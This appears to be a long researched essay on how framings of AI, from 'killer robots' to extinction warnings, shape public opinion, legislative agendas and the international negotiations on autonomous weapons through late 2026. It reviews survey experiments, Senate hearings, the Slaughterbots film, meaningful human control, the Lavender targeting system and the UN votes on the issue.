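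The people who bring a committee proposals may matter more than the metaphors it uses. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Kentucky's committee heard from government representatives, Microsoft and Google. Companies like these have the resources to keep a proposal ready for years until there is a chance to advance it. A tenants' association or a small union would find that harder.

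## How framings of AI change public opinion

A story can put a risk on the agenda without changing what people want done about it. The best evidence on how stories affect opinion comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to see different words or pictures and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups differ only by chance, a large enough difference in their answers can be attributed to what they saw. Researchers have run such experiments on autonomous weapons since 2013 and on AI in general since at least 2020. Most of the effects are small, and several expected effects did not appear.

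### The words "killer robots"

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The campaigners who began pressing for a ban in 2013 called these weapons "killer robots", and critics accused them of scaremongering. The political scientist Charli Carpenter decided to test the critics' assumption that the name makes people more afraid.

Carpenter (2013) surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov and described the results in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*, on the academic blog Duck of Minerva. One question about the weapons used dry military language for half of the sample and "lethal robots" for the other half. Another compared "autonomous weapons" with "killer robots". The answers were almost the same, and any differences fell within the margin of error. Nearly 40 per cent of the sample strongly opposed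 the weapons, and opposition was highest among active-duty troops.

With 500 people in each half, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about six percentage points, so the test rules out a large effect of the label but not one of three or four points.

Carpenter and Kevin Young later ran a fuller version, which they summarised for the political science site Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several about killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards. Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the most devoted viewers were even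 more opposed if they got the film questions first.

Young and Carpenter concluded that the public's hostility comes from legitimate fears about the weapons and not from the campaign's language. They have good evidence that the language made little difference. Showing that films made little difference is harder, because nearly everyone already knew the films and the experiment could only vary whether people were reminded of them. If decades of *Terminator* sequels had made all Americans more suspicious of armed robots, both groups would have had that suspicion before the survey, and comparing them would not have revealed it. The result for heavy viewers is consistent with such an influence, but those viewers chose to watch the films, and people who already distrust robots may enjoy stories about dangerous ones.

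Films can also have a gentler effect. The psychologist Appel and colleagues showed some participants a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role, and others a different film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterwards, which was associated with a stronger mental link between such robots and themselves.

The label seems to have affected news coverage. Campaigners told Carpenter that it had always been meant more to engage the media than to frighten the public. So it probably helped get the issue noticed, but did little to change the opinions of people who had noticed it.

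### What does move opinion on weapons

Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, tested how the reasons given for using autonomous weapons, rather than the names used for them, affect public support. Public opinion has some legal importance here because the Martens Clause, a passage in the treaties on the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience", and supporters of a ban cite polls as evidence of those dictates. Given no extra information, 48 per cent of Horowitz's respondents opposed autonomous weapons, 38 per cent supported them and the rest were unsure. Support rose when he described the weapons as protecting American troops or as more effective than the alternatives. He concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons offended the public conscience.

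Carpenter replied in another Duck of Minerva post with three objections. First, a survey of conscience should not give people information, because a leading question can get almost any answer. Second, all of the information Horowitz added favoured the weapons, and nobody read a version in which the robots malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians. Third, the experiment measured how far people would set aside a moral belief for practical reasons, which does not show that they lack the belief. Similarly, some people will accept torture if the question describes a ticking bomb and assumes that torture works, but most Americans opposed it throughout the Bush administration.

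Horowitz, in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that most people know so little about the subject that their answers to a bare question may hardly be opinions, and that in a real debate they would hear politicians and campaigners argue. He had left out a version in which the weapons were worse because Carpenter had already found that most people opposed them. That is a fair defence, but his experiment could therefore show only that support can rise. He had also used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to recruit. Carpenter's bare question better measures what people think now, while Horowitz's method better predicts how a debate would affect their views, provided that somebody tests both sides' arguments.

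*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a report of a talk by the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News, attributes to Horowitz the stronger claim that a cost-benefit framing raises support even when people hear that the weapons would be less effective than human forces. He says he never tested a version in which the weapons were definitively worse, so this claim must come from other work or from a misunderstanding.

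The clearest evidence on what people are worried about comes from *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023). In June 2022 the researchers gave 999 Americans a story in which a commander in a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria has to choose between a drone whose human pilot picks the target and one whose computer program does. With no further information, only 7 per cent of people preferred the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it were twice as high in a group told that the two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, which works out at roughly 13 per cent of people. When the piloted drone was modestly more likely to make that mistake, the odds were ten times those in the second group, or roughly 60 per cent of people. A much larger advantage in accuracy added little, and about a third of people still refused the autonomous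 drone.

The equal-risk version made a difference because people had been assuming that the autonomous drone was more likely to pick the wrong target. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, respondents guessed on average that its risk of doing so was 55 per cent, against 37 per cent for the piloted drone.

Other common arguments had less effect. A promise that officers would answer for unlawful deaths had no significant effect, although most people in a further survey of 1,037 thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for an autonomous drone's mistakes. A month after the main experiment, 836 of the participants answered questions about human dignity. Those who cared more about it were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but even a modest accuracy advantage over the piloted drone outweighed this concern. In the further survey, 71 per cent saw no difference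 in dignity between being killed by an autonomous drone and by a piloted one, while 41 per cent thought that killing by a program was less ethical. All the participants were Americans recruited online, and the link between concern for dignity and choice of drone is only a correlation.

These results make accuracy a risky argument for a campaign. A speaker who said in 2022 that autonomous weapons would kill more civilians than human pilots may have been right, but support won with that claim lasts only as long as people believe it. Rosendorf and colleagues expect the public to back the weapons if they turn out to be better at telling civilians from fighters.

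### Words and pictures about AI in general

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested frightening words and pictures together in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. In March 2020, 1,936 adults from a nationally representative American panel read a short definition of AI. Some also read that AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, others read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", and the rest read both messages or neither. Participants saw pictures of an Amazon Echo and the Siri logo, two real personal robots, or a Terminator and the film villain Ultron, or they saw no picture. Everyone then rated their support for developing, funding and banning AI, with the score for banning reversed.

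On a scale from 0 to 4, average support was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence, 2.41 among those who read the threatening one and 2.50 among those who read neither. Only the difference between the hopeful and threatening groups was statistically significant, and it was small, at 0.17 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the hopeful group would be more favourable than one from the threatening group about 55 per cent of the time. The pictures had no effect on their own, but they mattered a little when they matched the words. Support ranged from 2.70 among people who got the hopeful sentence with Siri to 2.22 among those who got the threatening one with the Terminator.

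A picture of a metal skull above a calm article may therefore change readers' opinions less than its critics suppose. But the survey measured whether people supported AI, not what they thought the danger was. A reader could come away falsely believing that the risk is a hostile robot and still support research funding as much as before. Whether a framing misleads depends on what readers believe the danger is, which most of these experiments did not measure.

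*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports on a 2025 survey experiment that asked people to imagine working at a technology company ten years in the future and believing that its largest model had subjective experience. Different groups read versions with safeguards, without safeguards or with no mention of them. The public's support for the project was 0.29 points lower than AI researchers' on a five-point scale. The results give some evidence of how people would react if they already held this belief, but they don't show whether a story could persuade people of it.

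Bingaman and colleagues suspected that their sentences were too brief and general, since research on nanotechnology had found stronger effects from risks to particular individuals. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) took a more practical approach in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and came to a similar view. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, with children close behind. Messages about extinction came last.

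Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that include the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, and they are open about wanting to mobilise the public on AI risk. That is no reason to dismiss their result, which is awkward for the many advocates who lead with extinction. The method has more serious limits. Participants had to rank messages against each other, so one theme would have come last even if all six were persuasive. The study didn't include a control group, so it can't show that any message changed a belief. Each theme was also judged on only three messages, so a single one could skew the result. One unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have scored about zero, in the middle of the range.

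People who find a message compelling also may not act on it. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message that fails with the public may still work on politicians. An advocate's post, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, credits the campaign group ControlAI with using extinction to win the public backing of more than a hundred parliamentarians, but argues that talking about extinction is the wrong way to build public pressure.

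### Do extinction stories distract the public?

Many critics worry less that talk of extinction will fail to persuade people than that it will distract them from the harm AI already does. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* accuses company executives of using images from *Terminator* and *The Matrix* to shift attention from current harm to potential threats. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment, replies in effect that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. That may be a good reason to discuss extinction, but it does not settle whether the discussion also does harm.

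Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how framings of AI affect the public in three experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, about catastrophic risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

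The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not seem to distract people from immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, since ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points in the first study and did not reliably change in the third. People in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe.

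In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some will look significant by chance. After correction for this, the result just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.051, against 0.05). It would be worrying on its own, but the third study, which was larger, found a change of +0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero.

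The title therefore slightly overstates the findings. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. The participants came from an online panel and answered immediately after reading. The experiments date from the first half of 2024, and public experience of AI has changed a great deal since. When Freire and colleagues reviewed the question in September 2026, they still relied on this work for the effect on individuals and treated the effect on institutions as an open question.

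### Do they distract lawmakers?

Opinion experiments can't show whether talk of extinction displaces policymakers' attention to bias. A person can rate every danger as more serious at once, but a committee that spends an afternoon on one subject can't spend it on another. The committee can, however, give AI more time overall. Suppose it used to spend ten hours a year on AI, all of it on bias, and now spends thirty, with ten on extinction and twenty on bias. Bias's share of the time has fallen by a third, but the hours spent on it have doubled. Talk of extinction has displaced bias only if the committee would otherwise have spent more than twenty hours on bias.

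*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into steps and finds most of them unsupported. In one version, such talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, and rapid development then made people worry about extinction. In another version, talk of extinction gives technology executives more influence. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract from present harms, but questions whether their prominence comes from talk of extinction. It also notes that companies have recently expressed strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brands.

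The record of the US Senate fits this sceptical view quite well. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when extinction was often in the news. Two were about journalism and election deepfakes. The other four had broader subjects, such as principles for regulation, and their titles don't show how the senators divided their time. Leach's own complaint is that the 21 witnesses, overwhelmingly from the technology industry, made some kinds of regulation look infeasible or even un-American. Leach is openly critical of the industry, but the point about witnesses doesn't depend on that, since companies can crowd out other views at a hearing on any subject, including extinction and copyright.

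The state committees' reports on AI covered present harms, though they ignored the danger of AI pursuing its own goals. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 61 per cent of the reports discussed discrimination and toxic content and 44 per cent discussed misinformation, close to the shares in the research literature. If anything crowded out present harms, it was economic promise. The researchers scored how fully each report covered benefits and risks in nine areas. For government services, the reports together scored 30 out of 36 for benefits and 21 for risks. For agriculture, they mentioned no risks.

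News coverage shows a similar balance. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analysed reporting from 27 countries and found that existential risk made up a small but not negligible part of it. Most coverage concerned present, tangible risks. Environmental damage got little attention, but stories about extinction were so few that they can hardly be the main reason.

The best example of displacement is the AI safety summit the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers, and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies were already working on bias and misinformation. This is a reasonable division of labour if those bodies do the work, but a summit gives a subject prestige that a standing committee does not. President Biden's executive order on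 AI, signed two days before the summit opened, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks.

Funding does not seem to have moved away from work on AI's present effects either, at least at first. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's previous grant to the group, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work largely on AI's present effects. But foundations decide slowly, and a few grants can't show what foundations would have given without the headlines about extinction.

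*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The essay adds that both sides of the debate in wealthy countries about present and future harms can overlook the harms that matter most in poorer countries, such as the disinformation campaigns that Kenya experienced before modern chatbots existed.

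On this evidence, talk of extinction probably did not push present harms off the agenda in the United States in 2023 and 2024. The narrower claim that it displaced them at particular events or among particular funders is more plausible but still needs a proper test. A test could compare otherwise similar committees that heard different amounts about extinction, and count the hours, amendments and money that went to each harm.

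### Why the effects may not last

Nearly all of these experiments measure opinion minutes after people have read something, with nobody to contradict it. In politics, people usually meet rival framings of the same issue, as the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman argued in 2007. They found that these framings can cancel out. A person who hears a rally described both as free speech and as a threat to public safety may end up near where they started. Whether people find an argument strong matters more than how often they hear it, so a campaign can't make a weak framing persuasive just by repeating it.

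Among these experiments, only Bingaman and colleagues' directly tests whether opposing framings of AI cancel out, and its result is inconclusive. People who read both the hopeful and the threatening sentence had an average support of 2.55. This was between the averages of the groups that read only one, as expected if the framings cancel out, but not significantly different from either. Those two groups differed by only 0.18 points, so the experiment would have needed many more people to detect cancellation.

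In later experiments, Chong and Druckman found that when people saw rival framings weeks apart, the most recent one often had the most influence, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. The exceptions were people who had formed a firm opinion at the start. Most people have had little reason to form a firm opinion about AI policy, so they may forget a headline about extinction within weeks. A framing that reaches them just before a vote could therefore matter more than its average effect suggests.

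Longer exposure might have a stronger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, asking about the risk, their confidence and the priority they gave it. An evening of argument is a much stronger treatment than five headlines. But people who attend a talk on extinction are not typical of the public, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same questions twice.

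### The regulation people want

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied people's policy choices rather than their fears. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared pairs of invented regulatory proposals, which varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices. Before choosing, everyone read a balanced account of the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, so the results show what people preferred after a two-sided framing.

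People chose proposals that put safety first about 56 per cent of the time and those that put innovation first about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. They also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but by only about three points each. The preference for safety was nearly the same in all three areas. It was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and modest in India, while in China it was too weak to rule out chance. The other two preferences varied more. Brazilians slightly favoured self-regulation by companies, Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules. Support for international rules was greatest for AI in warfare.

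Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally cared more about safety, while left-right ideology made no difference. They did not vary how frightened people were, so their results don't show that frightening people would build support for safety rules. People who worry about AI may differ from others in ways that also affect their views on regulation. Campaigners also have less need to frighten people than they tend to assume, because even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of the rating scale.

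The public does not see AI as an urgent problem. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey in which about 10,000 people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Politicians can ignore what a majority wants on AI if that majority cares more about other issues. In the seven-country study, highly educated, well-paid professionals, the group many politicians come from, also put less weight on safety than other people did. Lundgren and Tallberg judge that, of the major powers' approaches, the American emphasis on innovation and market-led governance is the furthest from what people want, including people in the United States.

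## Killer robots and the autonomous weapons talks

Lundgren and Tallberg asked people about three uses of AI, and people most wanted international rules for its use in warfare. Governments have been discussing such rules in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. Most people outside those meetings know the subject as "killer robots". In surveys, that name hardly changed anyone's opinion of the weapons, but it may still have helped build the coalition that wants a treaty and settle which machines the treaty would cover.

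### The film robot and the real weapons

In *The Terminator* (1984), a hostile computer network sends a human-shaped robot back in time to kill the mother of its future enemy. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, notes that the series has shaped public ideas of AI for almost forty years. The films have influenced specialists too. Paul Scharre, a former soldier who led the drafting of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, was struck by how much they influenced the debate. In a passage that the Estonian defence institute ICDS (2018) quotes, he wonders whether people would fear these weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the films.

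Real autonomous weapons are much less dramatic than the term "killer robots" suggests. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles until it detects an enemy radar, and then dives into it. The Phalanx gun on American warships can track and shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for an order. Few people have heard of either weapon, presumably because they attack radars and missiles rather than people.

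Most of the drones that kill people in Ukraine are not autonomous weapons. A pilot watches a video feed and picks the target, although software may steer the drone over the last few hundred metres. Targeting software sorts through surveillance data and recommends people or buildings to attack. It isn't itself a weapon, and a human approves the strike.

These distinctions explain why news reports in November 2026 seemed to contradict each other. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that humans still controlled, very remotely, the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported campaigners' claim that armies had already tested or used killer robots in Ukraine and Gaza. Both statements are defensible if "killer robot" can mean anything from a drone with some automatic guidance to a machine that selects its own victims.

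The same thing happened in 2021, when headlines announced that a killer robot had killed for the first time. They were based on a UN panel's report about Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that forces in Libya had used the year before. The panel said the drones were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that one had killed anybody on its own.

### How the campaign got its name

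Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics, told reporters in 2008 that autonomous robots could not reliably distinguish combatants from civilians, as the laws of war require. The following year he and other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They asked for help from the organisations that had campaigned against landmines and similar weapons, which refused.

Carpenter, who attended the first Geneva meeting, explained the refusal in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014). Since at least 2007, the press had illustrated stories about military robots with the Terminator and the Cylons of *Battlestar Galactica*. Experienced campaigners worried that the public would treat the issue as science fiction and accuse them of exploiting Hollywood fears. So the robot image held the cause back for several years before it helped.

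In 2012 a British group called Article 36 became the first non-governmental organisation to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. That November, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, subtitled *The Case Against Killer Robots*, which urged governments to prohibit fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. The text was more sober than the subtitle. It stated that such weapons did not yet exist and reported some experts' predictions that they could arrive in 20 to 30 years. In April 2013 a coalition led by Human Rights Watch launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

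The campaigners had decided that comparisons with the films were unavoidable, so they would raise the comparison themselves. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of such campaigns, cited a *Game of Thrones* character who advises turning an insult into armour. After that, they tried to avoid science fiction. Their first press release said they were not talking about the Terminator, their mascot was a friendly robot named David Wreckham, and their logo showed gears and crosshairs. With governments and military lawyers, they spoke of "fully autonomous weapons", proportionality and "meaningful human control".

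Greg McNeal accused the campaigners of scaremongering in *Forbes* in February 2013, before the campaign formally launched. An NBC News writer asked whether hysteria about a "robopocalypse" might hold back technology that could save lives. At the Geneva meeting in May 2014, the roboticist Ronald Arkin said that the coalition's case rested on "pathos" and "hype". He also made the serious argument that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than frightened or vengeful soldiers do, in which case a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

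The critics had a point about the name, which leaves many people picturing the wrong machine, but they were less fair to the campaign's claims. *Losing Humanity* stated clearly what did and didn't exist in 2012. No campaigner mentioned the Terminator or Robocop from the floor in May 2014, and the speakers who did were defending the weapons. One expert opened with a slide from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of "demonizing" anything. Taking the name from the films made it easy for opponents to respond to the films instead of the legal argument.

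### What Carpenter learned from campaigners

Carpenter treats the subject most fully in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), which draws on in-depth interviews with leading campaigners and observation at important campaign events. Scholars of international relations had often asserted that popular culture affects global policy, but had rarely investigated whether it does.

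One unexpected finding was that science fiction made it easier for people who disagreed to talk to each other. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, an early blog post on the idea, Carpenter called popular culture a "lubricant". Roboticists, officers, lawyers and activists saw the issue very differently, but most of them had seen the same films. A silly reference could break up a heated argument with a laugh and remind opponents that they had something in common. Carpenter also noted in the post that journalists and independent bloggers were doing most of the science-fiction framing, and campaign organisations much less.

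This is a believable account of how adversaries behave in a room together, and it describes a benefit of the robot image that doesn't depend on frightening anyone. But a joke that relaxes a delegate doesn't change the delegate's instructions. Interviews with campaigners can show why they acted and what they thought had worked, but not whether any government changed its position.

The interviews are also the best evidence for the common claim that the label won the issue early attention. The timing is consistent with that claim. Seven months after the campaign's launch, the members of the CCW agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and in May 2014 delegates from 87 countries attended the first meeting and heard 17 invited experts. That is very fast for disarmament diplomacy. The press liked the name, and the *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN".

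But a campaign with a dull name might have done nearly as well in 2013. Its leaders had already helped to win treaties against landmines and cluster bombs, and they knew the diplomats. American drone strikes were in the news. A UN human rights expert, Christof Heyns, called for a halt to the development of autonomous weapons that spring. Journalists had been using the robot image for six years without getting the subject onto any diplomatic agenda, which suggests that the subject needed an organisation behind it. The name probably got the campaign more coverage and made it easier to explain to new members. Nobody knows whether it brought the talks forward by a year or by a week.

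### *Slaughterbots*

Not all of the campaign's allies shared its restraint about science fiction. In November 2017, as a new CCW expert group held its first meeting, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technology, released a short film called *Slaughterbots*. In the film, an executive on a stage shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries just enough explosive to pierce a skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and, later, students who had shared a political video. Russell appears at the end to say that the film shows the result of combining technologies that already exist.

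The film showed the hardware much more realistically than the Terminator did. Its machines are small and cheap, and they have no feelings about their victims. Scharre, writing in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* a month later, accepted that the components were real but objected to the story. He said the plot assumed that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence could exist, that terrorists would get hold of military stocks, and that they could carry out coordinated attacks on a huge scale. Scharre found these assumptions questionable at best. He pointed out that armies were already learning to jam and shoot down small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also doubted that a treaty between governments would help against terrorists, who could adapt drones and software that anyone can buy.

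Russell and three colleagues replied to Scharre in the same magazine in January 2018, arguing that he had missed the importance of scale. A terrorist might modify a few commercial drones, but only an arms industry can produce millions of reliable weapons, and a treaty could prevent that industry from forming. They also thought he was too confident about defences.

The example of chemical weapons partly supports the reply. The Aum Shinrikyo cult made its own sarin and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, far fewer than a national stockpile could kill. But nerve agents are hard to make in quantity. A ban on autonomous weapons would be less able to keep the ingredients scarce, because small drones are ordinary consumer goods and software costs nothing to copy.

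Events since then have partly contradicted both sides. Governments now mass-produce small drones for killing people, and Ukraine alone makes millions a year, so Scharre's skepticism about mass production now looks wrong. NPR reports a UN finding that drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. The point about defences has held up better, since Ukrainians hang nets over roads and both armies jam each other's signals. But jamming has encouraged both armies to fit drones with software that can finish an attack after the pilot loses contact. This brings the weapon in the film a little closer, though unknown attackers with face-recognising swarms have not appeared.

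The film therefore gave a fair warning about cheap drones but was a poor guide to who would use them. Its remedy, a treaty on autonomous weapons, would also do little for the people in Sudan whom human pilots choose to kill.

### Meaningful human control

"Killer robot" is useless in a treaty because a court or weapons inspector couldn't tell from the term which weapons it covers. Lawyers instead adopted "meaningful human control", a phrase the NGO Article 36 introduced in a 2013 critique of British policy. It rests on the judgements that hardly anyone would accept a machine that applies force without any human control, and that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding why, is not really in control.

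The phrase shifted attention from the kind of machine to the conduct of the people using it, which lawyers can turn into duties. Those duties don't depend on whether the machine walks, flies or contains any AI. The people using a weapon need to know enough about the target and its surroundings to judge whether an attack is lawful, and the weapon has to behave predictably. Its operators may also have to limit where and how long it can search, and keep the ability to switch it off.

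The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, reached a similar result in 2021. It recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, prohibiting those that target people, and limiting the rest through rules on targets, place, duration and human supervision. The Phalanx gun would remain legal under suitable limits. Human Rights Watch, whose 2012 report asked for a general ban, now wants much the same. Its 2025 report called for a treaty to prohibit weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and to regulate the others (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Targeting and human control are a much better basis for a law than whether a weapon is a robot, and the campaign deserves credit for adopting them.

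The phrase has been less successful in texts that governments had to agree on. American officials have always preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of the Pentagon's policy of November 2012. They argue that a weapon can carry out a commander's intention without anyone controlling each of its actions. The 11 guiding principles that CCW members adopted in 2019 refer to human responsibility and "human-machine interaction". By late 2024 the expert group's working draft used a compromise wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

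"Meaningful" is vague too, and diplomats could argue about it for another decade, but they would be arguing about the question that matters, which is how much a soldier has to know before a weapon kills somebody.

The robot image survived more visibly in China's official position. In 2018 the Chinese delegation said that a weapon should count as unacceptable only if it had five characteristics, including that nobody could stop it once it had started and that it could evolve by itself beyond human expectations. No army would want such a weapon, so a ban limited to it would not have affected the Harpy or any other weapon that armies did want.

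### The software nobody called a robot

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published an investigation of Lavender, a program that the Israeli army used in Gaza. Intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, said that the software had flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that people often spent about 20 seconds checking a name. The Israeli military disputed the account, saying that it did not use AI to identify terrorists and that such systems only helped analysts, who had to make their own checks.

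If the officers were right, this was close to Article 36's second concern, that a person would approve whatever the computer suggested. But the Geneva talks would not have covered it, because a person in Gaza still intervened, however briefly. Edwards also distinguishes systems that help an operator identify targets from weapons that need no further approval.

The "killer robots" label may have delayed regulation by drawing attention to future weapons. If campaigners had spent the 2010s talking about computer-generated target lists instead of robots, governments might have had rules for those lists by 2023. The insistence on a pre-emptive ban also kept attention on the future, since a ban can only pre-empt something that doesn't exist yet. Governments that didn't want a treaty could condemn future machines while still buying existing ones. For years British policy defined an autonomous system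 as one capable of understanding "higher-level intent", a standard no existing weapon came near meeting. In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that this definition was out of step with almost everyone else's.

But the British definition was older than the campaign, so the campaign can't have caused it. In the same week that *Losing Humanity* appeared, the Pentagon defined autonomous weapons by their ability to select and engage targets. The CCW deals with weapons, and a database is not a weapon. Diplomats also took up military software outside the CCW. A 2023 American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, endorsed by more than 50 governments, covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. It is voluntary, and there is little sign that it restrained anyone in Gaza.

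The robot image probably drew the attention of journalists and the public to future machines. It had less effect on the diplomats, whose forum and definitions would have excluded targeting software anyway. Leaving that software out does harm, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not fix this unless its drafters applied the test of meaningful human control to the person who approves a list of targets.

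### The votes in New York

CCW members traditionally decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Frustrated supporters of a treaty took the issue to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by majority vote. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5. Similar resolutions passed by 161 to 3 in 2024 and by 156 to 5 in 2025.

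On 29 October 2026 the committee voted again, with 163 countries in favour, 5 against and 9 abstaining (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The totals had barely changed in three years, but the text had become more ambitious. The first resolution had mainly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The new one called on the CCW to advance to negotiations on an instrument.

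The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The United States had voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, when the weapons were already nicknamed "killer robots", and changed sides in 2025 under the same nickname, after a change of president.

These resolutions don't bind anyone. They do show that nearly every government will accept the idea of rules, a weaker commitment than support for a binding treaty. Edwards reports the campaign's count of 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, of which only a little over 70 had said that they were ready to move to negotiations. (At the midpoint of the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a lower figure, perhaps because not every country belongs to the CCW.)

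Public opinion also appeared to be on the supporters' side. Løvold cites an October 2026 poll in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. The poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which had made *Slaughterbots*, and few people would probably tell a pollster that they preferred AI weapons without any controls.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

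The CCW holds a major review every five years, and the seventh began in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 more in 2028 to produce a draft protocol, a binding addition to the treaty. Seven countries wanted to finish in 2027. The campaign had demanded a one-year deadline. According to Løvold, it had called a mandate for anything less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

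Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Stanciuc, citing Politico, writes that Russia then blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the other delegations continued informally. Russia had made clear beforehand that it preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

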